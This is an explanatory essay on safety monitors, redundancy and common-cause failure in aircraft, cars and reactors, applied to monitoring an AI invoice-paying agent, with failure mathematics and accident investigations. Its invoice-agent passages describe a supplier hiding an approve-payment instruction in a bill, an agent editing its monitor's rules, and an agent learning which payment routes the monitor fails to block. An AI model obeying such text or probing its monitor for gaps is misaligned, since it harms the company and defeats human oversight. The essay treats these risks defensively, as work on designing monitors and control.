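Airbus uses pairs that stop when they disagree, and Boeing uses groups of three that vote. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares the two arrangements for separately written programs. Suppose each program independently has a 90% chance of containing no faults, and that faulty programs all fail in the same way, which is the worst case. Voting gives a wrong result if at least two of the three programs are faulty, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. A pair is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, which has a probability of 0.1², or 1%. The pair is safer, but it stops more often because there is an 18% chance that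 exactly one of its programs is faulty. Voting doesn't protect Boeing's lanes against a fault in the program itself, because they all run the same program.

If such a fault occurs, the 777's pilots can switch off all three flight computers. Their controls then send signals directly to four mainly analogue units that move the control surfaces. Those units do not run the flight computers' program, so they do not have its faults.

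### Three levels of engine control

Cars are more sensitive to cost than airliners, and most cannot carry nine processors for the throttle. German carmakers therefore agreed on a cheaper design for electronic accelerators, called E-Gas. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, by nvdungx, describes its three levels from a practitioner's point of view.

Level 1 is the engine-control program. It reads the accelerator pedal, sets the throttle and runs basic checks on its sensors. Level 2 is a smaller program that checks whether the result makes sense. Suppose a driver presses the pedal lightly, and Level 2 calculates that this justifies at most 80 newton-metres of torque, the engine's turning force, but a wrong formula in Level 1 opens the throttle far enough to produce 150. Level 2 works out the actual torque from measurements such as the air flowing into the engine, finds that it exceeds the limit, and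 cuts the power. Level 2 only has to calculate an upper limit on torque, which is much easier than calculating the best throttle position.

Level 2 normally runs on the same processor as Level 1, so a processor that does arithmetic incorrectly could disable both. Level 3 therefore uses a separate chip to check the processor with the question-and-answer watchdog described earlier. If the processor gives wrong answers or none, the chip can shut off the throttle by itself. The program on the processor still checks the engine. This arrangement needs one main processor and a cheap chip, whereas full duplication would need two main processors. nvdungx recommends it for functions with moderate safety requirements and prefers more duplication for the strictest ones.

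Some throttle designs do not check for wrong formulas. Mauser and Thurner's *Electric Throttle Control* describes a system with two processors that check each other by running representative instructions. Its designers assumed that the software was correct and checked only for hardware faults, such as corrupted memory, so the system would have accepted the incorrect value of 150 newton-metres.

The inputs need checking too. Many cars have two pedal sensors with different response curves. If one sensor gives 1 to 4 volts over the pedal's range and the other gives exactly half as much, a short circuit between their wires makes both give the same voltage, which cannot happen when both work properly. With identical sensors, the short would be undetectable because their voltages normally match. In Delphi's throttle control, the checking processor also read the sensors directly, according to *Monitor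 Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (2014). The same article quotes guidance from MISRA, a British motor-industry body, that the two channels must "provide truly independent detection and reaction to errors".

A monitor that detects a fault but cannot cut the power is useless, so the E-Gas guidelines require the car to test its shut-off circuits in every driving cycle. They also distinguish an assumed fault from a confirmed one, so that a single odd reading does not stop the engine. They allow a complete stop only when no milder reaction would keep the car controllable.

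### Interference and shared causes

Because Level 1 and Level 2 share a processor, a carmaker has to show that a failure in one cannot spread to the other and violate a safety requirement. The ISO 26262 standard calls this freedom from interference. It lists three main routes by which a failure can spread in software. Level 1 could overrun its time and leave none for Level 2, overwrite Level 2's memory, or pass it corrupted data. The usual protections are reserved time windows, hardware that blocks writes to another program's memory, and checksums on messages.

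A backup can interfere with the system it is meant to protect. The Seattle Times reported that during the 777's development, Boeing at first could not run all three flight computers at once without crashing their shared data bus.

Freedom from interference is weaker than independence. If Level 1 and Level 2 both use a speed sensor that reads too low, both will be wrong even though neither interferes with the other. ISO 26262 counts two parts as independent only if neither a failure that spreads from one to the other nor a failure of both from a shared cause could breach a safety requirement. If a manufacturer shows independence, the standard lets it divide a strict requirement between the two parts. This can save money, because the manufacturer can then develop a complicated function by ordinary methods and apply the expensive safety methods mainly to the monitor.

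Engineers support such a claim with a dependent-failure analysis. They list everything the two parts share and show how they have removed each item or limited its effect. The table gives the main items, with an equivalent of each for an invoice agent and its monitor.

| Shared cause | How it defeats a monitor in a vehicle | How it defeats a monitor of an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage dip upsets both processors | One cloud outage stops the agent and the monitor |
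| Clock | A slow clock makes late outputs look punctual | Both take a wrong date from one server and accept an expired contract |
| Inputs | Both programs read the same stuck sensor | Both read the same forged invoice |
| Specification | Both programs apply the same wrong limit | Both follow the outdated $50,000 threshold |
| Tools | One compiler puts the same mistake into both | One scanning program misreads an amount for both |
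| Staff | One engineer misunderstands a requirement twice | One team writes the agent's instructions and the monitor's rules |

The analysis relies mostly on judgement. It produces a list of causes and countermeasures but no reliable figure for how often the two parts will fail together, and it can miss a cause that nobody thought of. The engineers who specified the A320's computers would have considered overheating, but the faulty batch did not match its specification.

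Specification mistakes deserve particular attention because testing is less likely to remove them than other mistakes. Tests compare a program with its specification, so a program that follows a wrong specification passes. Bishop describes an experiment in Karlsruhe in which three teams wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor. The specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

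Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, sort deliberate differences by whether they guard against mistakes in the overall design, in detailed coding, or in the supporting compilers, operating systems and chips. Differences in the overall design tend to produce differences further down, but not the reverse. For example, programs built on different algorithms are unlikely to trigger the same compiler fault. By this classification, Boeing's three processors guard only against faults in the supporting tools and chips, while Airbus's secondary computers guard against all three kinds of mistake. Littlewood and Strigini caution that nobody has the statistics to rank such choices by their effect on reliability, but they think keeping the development efforts separate is probably the most important step.

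### Handing over to a simpler controller

The secondary computers on Airbus planes and the direct controls on the 777 are simpler than what they replace, so engineers can verify them more thoroughly. Lui Sha made this into a general design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system as long as the system stays in states from which a simple, verified controller could recover. A monitor triggers a switch to the simple controller before the system leaves those states. The complex controller can contain any number of faults without endangering the system, provided that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work.

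Sha's example was the 777, whose secondary control mode drew on well-understood methods from the older 747. The example fits only partly, because Bartley describes the computers entering the secondary mode when equipment fails, for instance when they lose all airspeed data, rather than when a monitor finds the normal mode's commands dangerous.

In 2017, ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the idea into F3269, a standard for drones, and in 2021 it extended the standard to other aircraft. Its term for the method is run-time assurance. The standard covers the monitor, the switch, one or more recovery functions, and the inputs, since a monitor that receives the wrong altitude will switch at the wrong time.

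Working out when to switch is straightforward for a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. Suppose a complex program drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the simple controller can do only one thing, which is to brake at 5 m/s². From the moment the monitor detects a problem, it takes 0.5 s for the brakes to act. In that time the car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. Braking from speed *v* at a constant rate *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which here is 400/10 = 40 m. The monitor therefore has to switch when the obstacle is still 50 m away. In general, the switching distance is

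*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*,

where *t* is the total delay. At 49 m, a perfect monitor and perfect brakes would still be too late.

A slower monitor has to intervene earlier, and the penalty grows with speed.

| Delay before braking | Switching distance at 20 m/s | Switching distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 42 m | 93 m |
| 0.5 s | 50 m | 105 m |
| 2 s | 80 m | 150 m |

The delay includes the time between checks. A monitor that runs every 100 ms may find the obstacle up to 2 m closer than the limit, and one that waits for three failed checks in a row may find it up to 6 m closer. The designer has to add this extra distance to the 50 m. Reserving more processor time for the monitor can shorten the delay, so the complex program can drive closer to obstacles before the monitor takes control away from it.

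The formula also assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, although the complex controller is still in charge and may be faulty. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for that half second, it covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. Braking then takes 44.1 m, which raises the safe distance to just over 54 m. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, uses the same reasoning in rules it published in 2017, but also allows for the movement of the car in front. If that car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake no harder than 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 m to stop, so a gap of about 29 m is enough.

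Caution has drawbacks here as well. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the original distance rises from 50 to 90 m. If a monitor always assumed the road was wet, it would be safe, but on dry days it would often take control from a program that was driving well. That would annoy passengers, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

### Checking learned drivers and pilots

Engineers cannot verify a large neural network line by line, so developers of driverless cars often use a version of this arrangement called doer and checker. The doer, which may be a learned model, proposes a path for the next few seconds. The checker tests whether the path stays on the road and keeps a safe distance from other objects. It can be a short program with fixed rules, because testing a path is easier than finding a good one.

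The checker still has to know where the other objects are. If it gets that information from the doer's own vision model, and the model has missed a pedestrian, the checker will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. A separate sensor, such as a radar or laser scanner, helps because it can detect something solid in the way without identifying it. It will also cause some unnecessary stops for steam or blowing plastic bags.

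Waymo's safety reports describe a second computer in each car that runs in the background throughout every trip and brings the car to a safe stop if the main computer fails. Most of the time, this reserved computer produces nothing useful. It also has to do more than brake, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is in danger. To pull over, it must find the hard shoulder and merge through traffic, so its program can't be simple.

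Another kind of monitor checks the situation rather than the output. Mauritz proposed one that tests whether a driverless car remains within limits that its developers have verified in simulation. Such a monitor could flag a snowstorm if the simulations included none. Its reliability depends on the simulations, which may have made some problems easier than they are on a real road.

Aviation regulators have also begun to ask for monitors. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers to build learned systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the range and statistical distribution for which the developers have demonstrated performance. It also asked for a similar check on outputs. EASA proposed more formal specifications in late 2025. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has drafted a process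 standard for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324. The standard works alongside the existing safety process for aircraft systems, which lets designers use a monitor or a backup to limit the effect of a wrong output.

Checking whether an input falls within the training distribution is the difficult part. A camera system that finds runways might have been trained on images with low sun and images with snow, but none with both. Simple range checks on brightness and temperature would accept the combination. To detect that the image as a whole is unusual, the designer generally needs a statistical model or another neural network, which must also be verified.

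*(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026) sketches three possible roles for AI in a cockpit and gives each a tentative assurance level, on a scale from A (strictest) to E. An adviser that searches documents and reads messages from air traffic control might need level C. A virtual co-pilot that lands the aircraft if the pilot falls ill might need level B, along with limits on its authority and perhaps a vote. An emergency helper that invents a solution to an unforeseen problem might also need level B. All three levels are less strict than A, the level to which Airbus develops its flight-control systems. The emergency helper looks the hardest to monitor, because nobody can specify in advance what an acceptable solution would be.

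### What carries over to the invoice agent

A company could copy Airbus by having a second model process each bill separately and blocking the payment if the results differ. Amounts and account numbers are easy to compare. How the monitor differs from the agent matters more than the number of models. Two models from different suppliers that follow the same outdated procedure are like Boeing's lanes, which run one program on different processors. A monitor that takes its threshold from the current policy would be more likely to stop the $45,000 consultancy bill, even if it used the same model as the agent.

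Language models introduce a new form of interference, through the text they read. A supplier could hide a sentence in an invoice telling any model that reads it to approve the payment. The agent and a model reviewer would both read the sentence, so memory protection and separate servers would not help. A rule that compares the bank details with the supplier's record would not be affected, because it does not interpret text. The company also has to prevent the agent from editing the monitor's rules or making payments by another route. The simplest way is to give the bank password only to the monitor and have it send the approved payments.

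The Simplex design also needs a simple controller to take over. For routine bills, this could be a short program that pays only those bills that exactly match a purchase order and a delivery record and go to an account the company has used before. Engineers could test that program thoroughly, but it couldn't handle a disputed consultancy bill. The only fallback for such a bill is the queue, and a supplier who waits there for months may stop deliveries.

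A car 50 m from an obstacle can still stop in time, but a bank transfer may be impossible to reverse once the bank has accepted it. The monitor therefore has to finish checking a payment before the agent sends it, so a slow check delays the payment instead of allowing a loss.

A switching rule can still limit losses that build up over many payments. Suppose the payment tool allows one payment a minute of at most $6,000, and the company wants no more than $200,000 to go to new suppliers before a person reviews them. A monitor that reads the bank's records takes five minutes to detect a payment and halt the agent. The agent could send another $30,000 in that time, so the monitor has to act when the total reaches $170,000. If the delay grew to 20 minutes, it would have to act at $80,000. This calculation depends on the payment tool's two limits, because without them a single payment could exceed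 the full $200,000.

The company should also test its means of stopping the agent, as a car does in every driving cycle. Each morning it could send a dummy payment that breaks a rule and confirm that it never reaches the bank. This would reveal a monitor that still raises alarms but can no longer block anything, perhaps after someone changed the payment software.

The hardest condition to meet is that the check be simpler than the task. An E-Gas monitor needs only an upper limit on torque, and the check on a car's path needs only distances and speeds. Rule monitors for language-model agents can be just as simple when they check account numbers or look for missing approvals. But to judge whether the consultants did $45,000 worth of work, a monitor would have to read the contract, the reports and perhaps the emails, which is roughly what the agent already does. Such a monitor is about as complicated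 as the agent and as hard to verify, so the company cannot use it as the simple, trusted part.

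## The mathematics of a monitor and its system failing together

Suppose the invoice agent misjudges one bill in 1,000, and a monitor that judges the same bills separately also misjudges one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates implies that both will misjudge the same bill once in a million bills. This is valid only if the monitor is as accurate on the bills the agent misjudges as on the rest. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn against multiplying failure rates this way for safety systems with two channels, because the channels tend to fail on the same occasions.

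The company could avoid the sum by measuring how often the monitor misses the agent's own mistakes, but at 1,440 bills a day, it would take nearly two years to collect 1,000 mistakes. A monitor whose failures were independent of the agent's would miss only one of them. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the overlap from less data.

### The beta factor

The simplest estimate uses the beta factor (*β*), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partner. If each component fails 1,000 times per million demands and *β* is 5%, 50 of those failures are shared and 950 are not. A shared failure disables both components, while the other failures coincide only by chance, about 0.9 times per million demands. The joint rate is therefore about 51 per million, roughly fifty times the 1 per million expected if all failures were independent. Even if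 engineers eliminated every unshared failure, the joint rate would fall only to 50 per million.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating *β*, on matters such as physical separation and staff training. It gives values of 0.5 to 5% for the processors that make decisions and 1 to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and found values of 11 to 20%, compared with 5 to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. With *β* at 15%, the pair in the example would fail together about 151 times in a million.

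Even good records leave *β* uncertain. Hauge and colleagues found 54 dangerous failures among instruments that measure liquid levels. Thirteen of these came from three events in which a shared cause disabled nine, two and two instruments. Depending on the formula, those data give a *β* of 13, 18 or 24%. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component in a group, although real events often disable only some. This assumption does no harm with one agent and one monitor, but it would matter for a panel of five reviewers.

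An invoice agent and its monitor have no comparable maintenance history, and *β* could change whenever the company changes a model or an instruction. A *β* of 5% would mean that only one in twenty of the agent's mistakes had a cause that also made the monitor fail. That seems optimistic for two copies of one model that read the same procedure.

### Bills that are hard for everyone

Two programs can tend to fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this by the fact that some inputs are harder than others. For any input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would get *x* wrong. If two teams work separately, the chance that both get *x* wrong is *θ*(*x*)². The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of *θ*²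 over all inputs. By the definition of variance,

mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term on the right is the product we would get if the failures were independent. The second term is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of bills are ordinary and 10% are hard.

| Kind of bill | Share of bills | One program fails | Both programs fail |
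|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.81% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.69% |

Multiplying the two average failure rates gives 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, but both programs fail together nearly seven times as often. When the first program fails, there is an 82% chance that the bill is a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing on it is about 34% instead of 5%.

Failures are dependent because difficulty varies from case to case, not because it is high. If each program had a 41% chance of failing on every bill, their failures would be independent. Even very reliable programs can have strongly dependent failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example in which 99% of demands never cause a failure. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%, which is about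 110 times what independence would predict.

Software engineers can rarely estimate *θ*, because it is an average over programs that nobody has written. Littlewood and colleagues stress that the theory therefore gives no reliability figure for a particular pair. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) uses the theory as background for programs that AI agents write, where extra versions are cheaper. The theory also fits repeated runs of one model fairly well, if *θ*(*x*) is taken as the share of runs that misjudge a given bill. The company could estimate that share by running the bill fifty times and counting the mistakes, provided it already knew the right answer. But these runs would not show which bills a different model tends to misjudge.

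Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, which may not be true for an invoice agent. If the share of hard bills doubled to 20% at the end of a quarter, each program would fail on 9% of bills and the pair on about 3.4%, with no change in either program. A supplier who discovers a kind of bill that gets past both the agent and the monitor can send more of them. An agent also creates some of its own inputs, since a mistake early in a task changes what it reads later.

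Testing the pair directly avoids estimating *θ* but requires many invoices. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in a million, it requires about 4.6 million, or nearly nine years of invoices. These tests also need a realistic mix of inputs. The cautious rule is to restart the count after any repair, so a company that updated its model twice a year would never finish the one-in-a-million test.

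### A monitor that finds different things hard

If one program finds consultancy bills hard and the other finds foreign-currency bills hard, the second program may do well exactly where the first does badly. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams build by different methods, such as different languages or testing regimes. Each method, A or B, then has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both programs fail is

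mean of *θ*ᴀ*θ*ʙ = (mean of *θ*ᴀ)(mean of *θ*ʙ) + covariance of *θ*ᴀ and *θ*ʙ.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the agent fails on 41% of consultancy bills and 1% of the rest, while the monitor fails on 41% of foreign-currency bills and 1% of the rest. Suppose also that each kind makes up a tenth of all bills and no bill is both. Each program then fails on 5% of bills overall, but they fail together on only 0.09%, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent.

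Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify in advance a claim of negative covariance for a real system. Bishop does describe a real case in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Two programs each had a fault in a similar function, but one fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other a wrong 0, so the two faults could not cause errors at the same time.

The same programs also had faults that coincided because of what Bishop calls error masking, which makes visible failures coincide even when the underlying mistakes are unrelated. Suppose both the agent and the monitor hold a bill if the amount is too high, the supplier is new or the purchase order is missing. Each wrongly judges the amount too high 10% of the time, independently of the other. The mistake changes the decision only if none of the conditions actually applies, which might be true of 20% of bills. Each program therefore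 wrongly holds 2% of all bills, and both wrongly hold the same bill 0.2% of the time, five times the 0.04% expected if the wrong holds were independent. Error masking can happen wherever a program reduces many inputs to a few outputs.

A more independent monitor is not always the better choice. If the agent that fails on 5% of bills is paired with a crude monitor that fails on 40% of bills of every kind, their failures are independent, but both still fail on 2% of bills. If the monitor were instead a second program as good as the agent, with the same weaknesses, both would fail on 1.69%. When either program can stop a payment, a pair that uses different methods is the better choice if the methods are equally reliable on average. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for systems in which two out of three programs must agree.

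Improving both programs doesn't necessarily increase the advantage of using two instead of one. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) compared the failure rates of single programs and voting groups of three in two sets of experimental data. As the programs became more reliable, the advantage of voting tended to grow in one set and shrink in the other. Testing is one possible reason for a shrinking advantage, because it makes each program more reliable but may also reduce the differences between them, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* discusses. A company that tunes its agent and its monitor on the same collection of bad bills runs this risk, since the mistakes that remain in both will be ones the collection did not contain.

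### Why extra votes stop helping

Asking a model reviewer the same question ten times and taking the majority answer looks like a cheap way to get ten opinions. How much it adds depends on the correlation *r* between the votes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. If a single vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* votes has variance

(*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal shows that *n* correlated votes are worth

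*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, ten votes are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many votes the company buys, the total never exceeds 1/*r*.

| Number of votes | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 | Worth at *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

The formula describes how precise an average is, so it only roughly indicates how often a majority is wrong. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single correlation could describe programs whose chance of failing together varies from input to input. In the example with ordinary and hard bills, *r* is about 0.3, so even an unlimited number of votes would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones. Yet a large enough panel would judge nearly every bill correctly, because even on hard bills 59% of the votes are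 right. If the failure rate on hard bills were 60%, the same panel would get nearly all the hard bills wrong, and adding votes would make the result worse. The outdated $50,000 threshold is similar, because every vote that relies on it will be wrong about a $45,000 bill.

Small panels gain less than they would if their programs were independent, even when most votes are right. In the first version of the example, a majority of three fails on 3.7% of bills, compared with 5% for a single program and 0.7% for three independent ones. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the fraction of the expected gain that voting delivers, which here is about 31%. Eckhardt and Lee considered a less extreme case in which a single program fails twice in 10,000 demands. To get below one failure in a billion, a system would need five programs if they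 were independent, but seventeen under Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions about difficulty.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby noticed that this difference makes it valid to multiply the primary system's failure rate by the probability that the secondary system contains any fault, rather than by the secondary system's failure rate.

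In Littlewood and Rushby's model, *p*ᴀ is the chance that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and *p*ʙ is the chance that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so it is independent of whether A fails on that demand, and the chance that the system fails is at most *p*ᴀ × *p*ʙ. Hard inputs no longer matter, because a perfect channel handles them too.

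If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, *C*, for doubts about anything the channels share, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. The total is roughly *C* + *p*ᴀ*p*ʙ. They suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, in line with the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for such claims. This brings the total to about two in 100,000. Reducing both *p*ᴀ and *p*ʙ to one in 10,000 would make their product one in 100 million but would only halve the total.

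The weakest part of the argument is the figure for *p*ʙ. Testers cannot count perfect programs the way they count failures, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of estimating such probabilities. They consider values between 1% and 0.01% credible for a very simple channel mathematically proved to meet its specification. They also cite a way to combine uncertain estimates, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that *p*ᴀ is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident of the same for *p*ʙ, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

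A perfect monitor can also check the wrong thing. In 1997, software on an American Airlines Airbus treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as impossible, and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, so the software reset the connection, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified. They treat the choice of what to monitor as a separate source of error, and count false alarms separately too.

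For the invoice agent, a rule that compares account numbers with the supplier's record might be simple enough to be perfect. A model reviewer is not that simple, so its *p*ʙ is effectively 1 and the bound is no better than the agent's own failure rate. But the rule would cover only some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 bad payments per million, 300 of them to the wrong account. If the rule has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound on wrong-account payments falls from 300 to 3 per million. The other 700 are unaffected, so the bound on all bad payments is still about 703 per million.

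The argument also assumes that a fault in the monitor does not make the agent more likely to misbehave. That is reasonable for a reactor's computer, which does not look for gaps in the backup system, but an agent that tries several ways to complete a payment could learn which ones the monitor fails to block. If it then attempted bad payments on one bill in ten instead of one in 1,000, a 1% chance of an imperfect monitor would raise the bound from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

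### A monitor that has stopped without notice

These calculations all assume that the monitor is running. A monitor that has failed silently raises no alarms, just like a working monitor when nothing is wrong. If it fails at a constant rate *L* per hour, the probability that it has failed *t* hours after its last successful test is about *Lt* when *Lt* is small. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* averages this probability over the interval between tests. With a test every *T* hours, the probability rises steadily from zero to about *LT*, so its average is about *LT*/2.

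Suppose the invoice monitor fails silently once in 10,000 hours on average.

| Test interval | Share of time the monitor is dead |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.12% |
| 1 week | 0.84% |
| 30 days | 3.6% |
| 1 year | 33% |

The last figure comes from the exact exponential formula, because *LT*/2 would give 44%, which is too high. With a test every 30 days, a monitor that misses only 0.1% of bad payments while it is working would miss about 3.7% overall. The company would gain far more from daily tests than from a better monitor.

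A second monitor helps less than one might expect if the company tests both on the same day, because both are then most likely to be dead just before the next test. Time since the last test has the same effect here as difficulty does in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. The chance that both are dead averages (*LT*)²/3, whereas multiplying each monitor's average chance of being dead would give (*LT*)²/4. With 30-day tests, these are 0.17% and 0.13%. The company can make the covariance slightly negative by testing one monitor in the middle of the other's interval. This reduces the chance that both are dead to about 0.11%, because the two are never both close to their next test.

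Both monitors can still fail together from a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that a sudden shared failure has lasted half the test interval, on average, by the time a test reveals it. With a *β* of 5%, such failures alone would disable both monitors 0.18% of the time. Staggered tests would help here too, since the next test of either monitor could reveal the problem, provided someone then checked the other one.

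The constant rate *L* suits parts that break at random. Monitoring software more often stops working because somebody has changed something, such as the format of the payment log, so a test right after each change is more useful than one on a fixed date. The formula also assumes that a test finds every failure. A dummy payment to an unknown account shows that the account rule still works, but it would not show that the monitor had stopped reading purchase orders.

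### When almost every alarm is false

False alarms outnumbered real ones even in the earlier example, where one invoice in 100 was bad. An agent's bad actions may be much rarer. Suppose one action in 100,000 is bad, and the monitor catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound ones. Among ten million actions, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 sound actions. Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. At two minutes an alarm, a reviewer would spend about 336 hours finding those 95.

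Catching all 100 bad actions would raise the share of real alarms to only 0.99%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more. The table assumes a detection rate of 95% throughout.

| Bad actions | Real alarms if 0.1% of sound actions trigger one | Real alarms if 0.01% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.94% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 90% |

In a cascade, a second check examines the alarms from the first. This can remove many of the false alarms, but only if the two checks don't flag the same sound actions. Both may flag an unusual but legitimate bill, so dependence between the checks affects false alarms as well as missed faults.

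The calculation requires the rate of bad actions, which a company with a new agent doesn't know and which can change suddenly. If an attacker raised that rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, about half the alarms would be real, but reviewers might already be used to ignoring them.

The calculation also treats each action as a separate event. An agent that adopts a bad plan may take twenty bad actions in a row, so the 100 bad actions could belong to only five incidents. One alarm that somebody takes seriously may be enough to stop an incident. But a 95% detection rate could also mean that the monitor detects most bad plans and misses all twenty actions of the others.

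## Accident investigations in which the checks failed

Engineers can use probability theory to estimate how often a monitor and its system will fail together, but not to predict the shared cause. Accident investigators have traced some of these causes in detail. Two identical units can share a coding mistake, several computers can act on the same bad reading, and one faulty update can reach every machine at once. Investigators have also found accidents in which nobody had built the check that would have helped.

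### The same code in both units: Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One guided the rocket while the other, with identical hardware and software, ran as a standby. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, traced the loss to a number that was too large for the units' software to convert.

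The software in Ariane 5's two inertial reference units converted a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed to a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Programmers had written the code for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

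The software detected the error immediately but responded wrongly, because the designers had planned only for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down a broken unit and switch to a working one. Both units were healthy. The error came from a routine that aligns a unit before launch and has no purpose after lift-off. The routine ran for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed it to keep running in case the countdown paused late, which happened once, in 1989.

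A limit on computing load contributed to the accident. Engineers wanted to keep the unit's computer no more than 80% busy, so they protected only four of the seven variables they had found to be at risk of a failed conversion. They believed that the other three, including the one whose conversion failed, were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody tested that belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The computer was also running a routine that was no longer needed, which took up processor time.

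Full-system simulations could have revealed the problem, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models of the units instead of the real ones. The inquiry recommended testing with as much real equipment as possible and switching off the alignment routine at lift-off. It also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates. This rule suits a rocket better than an invoice agent, which can usually pause. Shared code could cause a similar failure in the invoice agent, because a badly formatted bill that crashed it would also crash an identical standby that took over its queue.

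### The same bad data in every computer: Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (ATSB, 2011), explains how bad data passed two checks.

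The aircraft had three units that supplied the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two minutes before the dive, one unit began sending short spikes of false values, probably because its processor was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit's built-in tests found errors in some of its other data and marked those data as invalid. None of the tests could detect this problem in the air data, so the unit sent the false angles of attack marked as valid.

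The second check was in the flight computers, which normally used the average of the first two units' angles. If either angle differed greatly from the other two readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled a single spike well, but it could not handle a second spike that arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired. If the three units reported 50, 2 and 2 degrees at that moment, the average of the first two would be 26 degrees, whereas the middle-value method that Boeing uses on the 777 would give 2.

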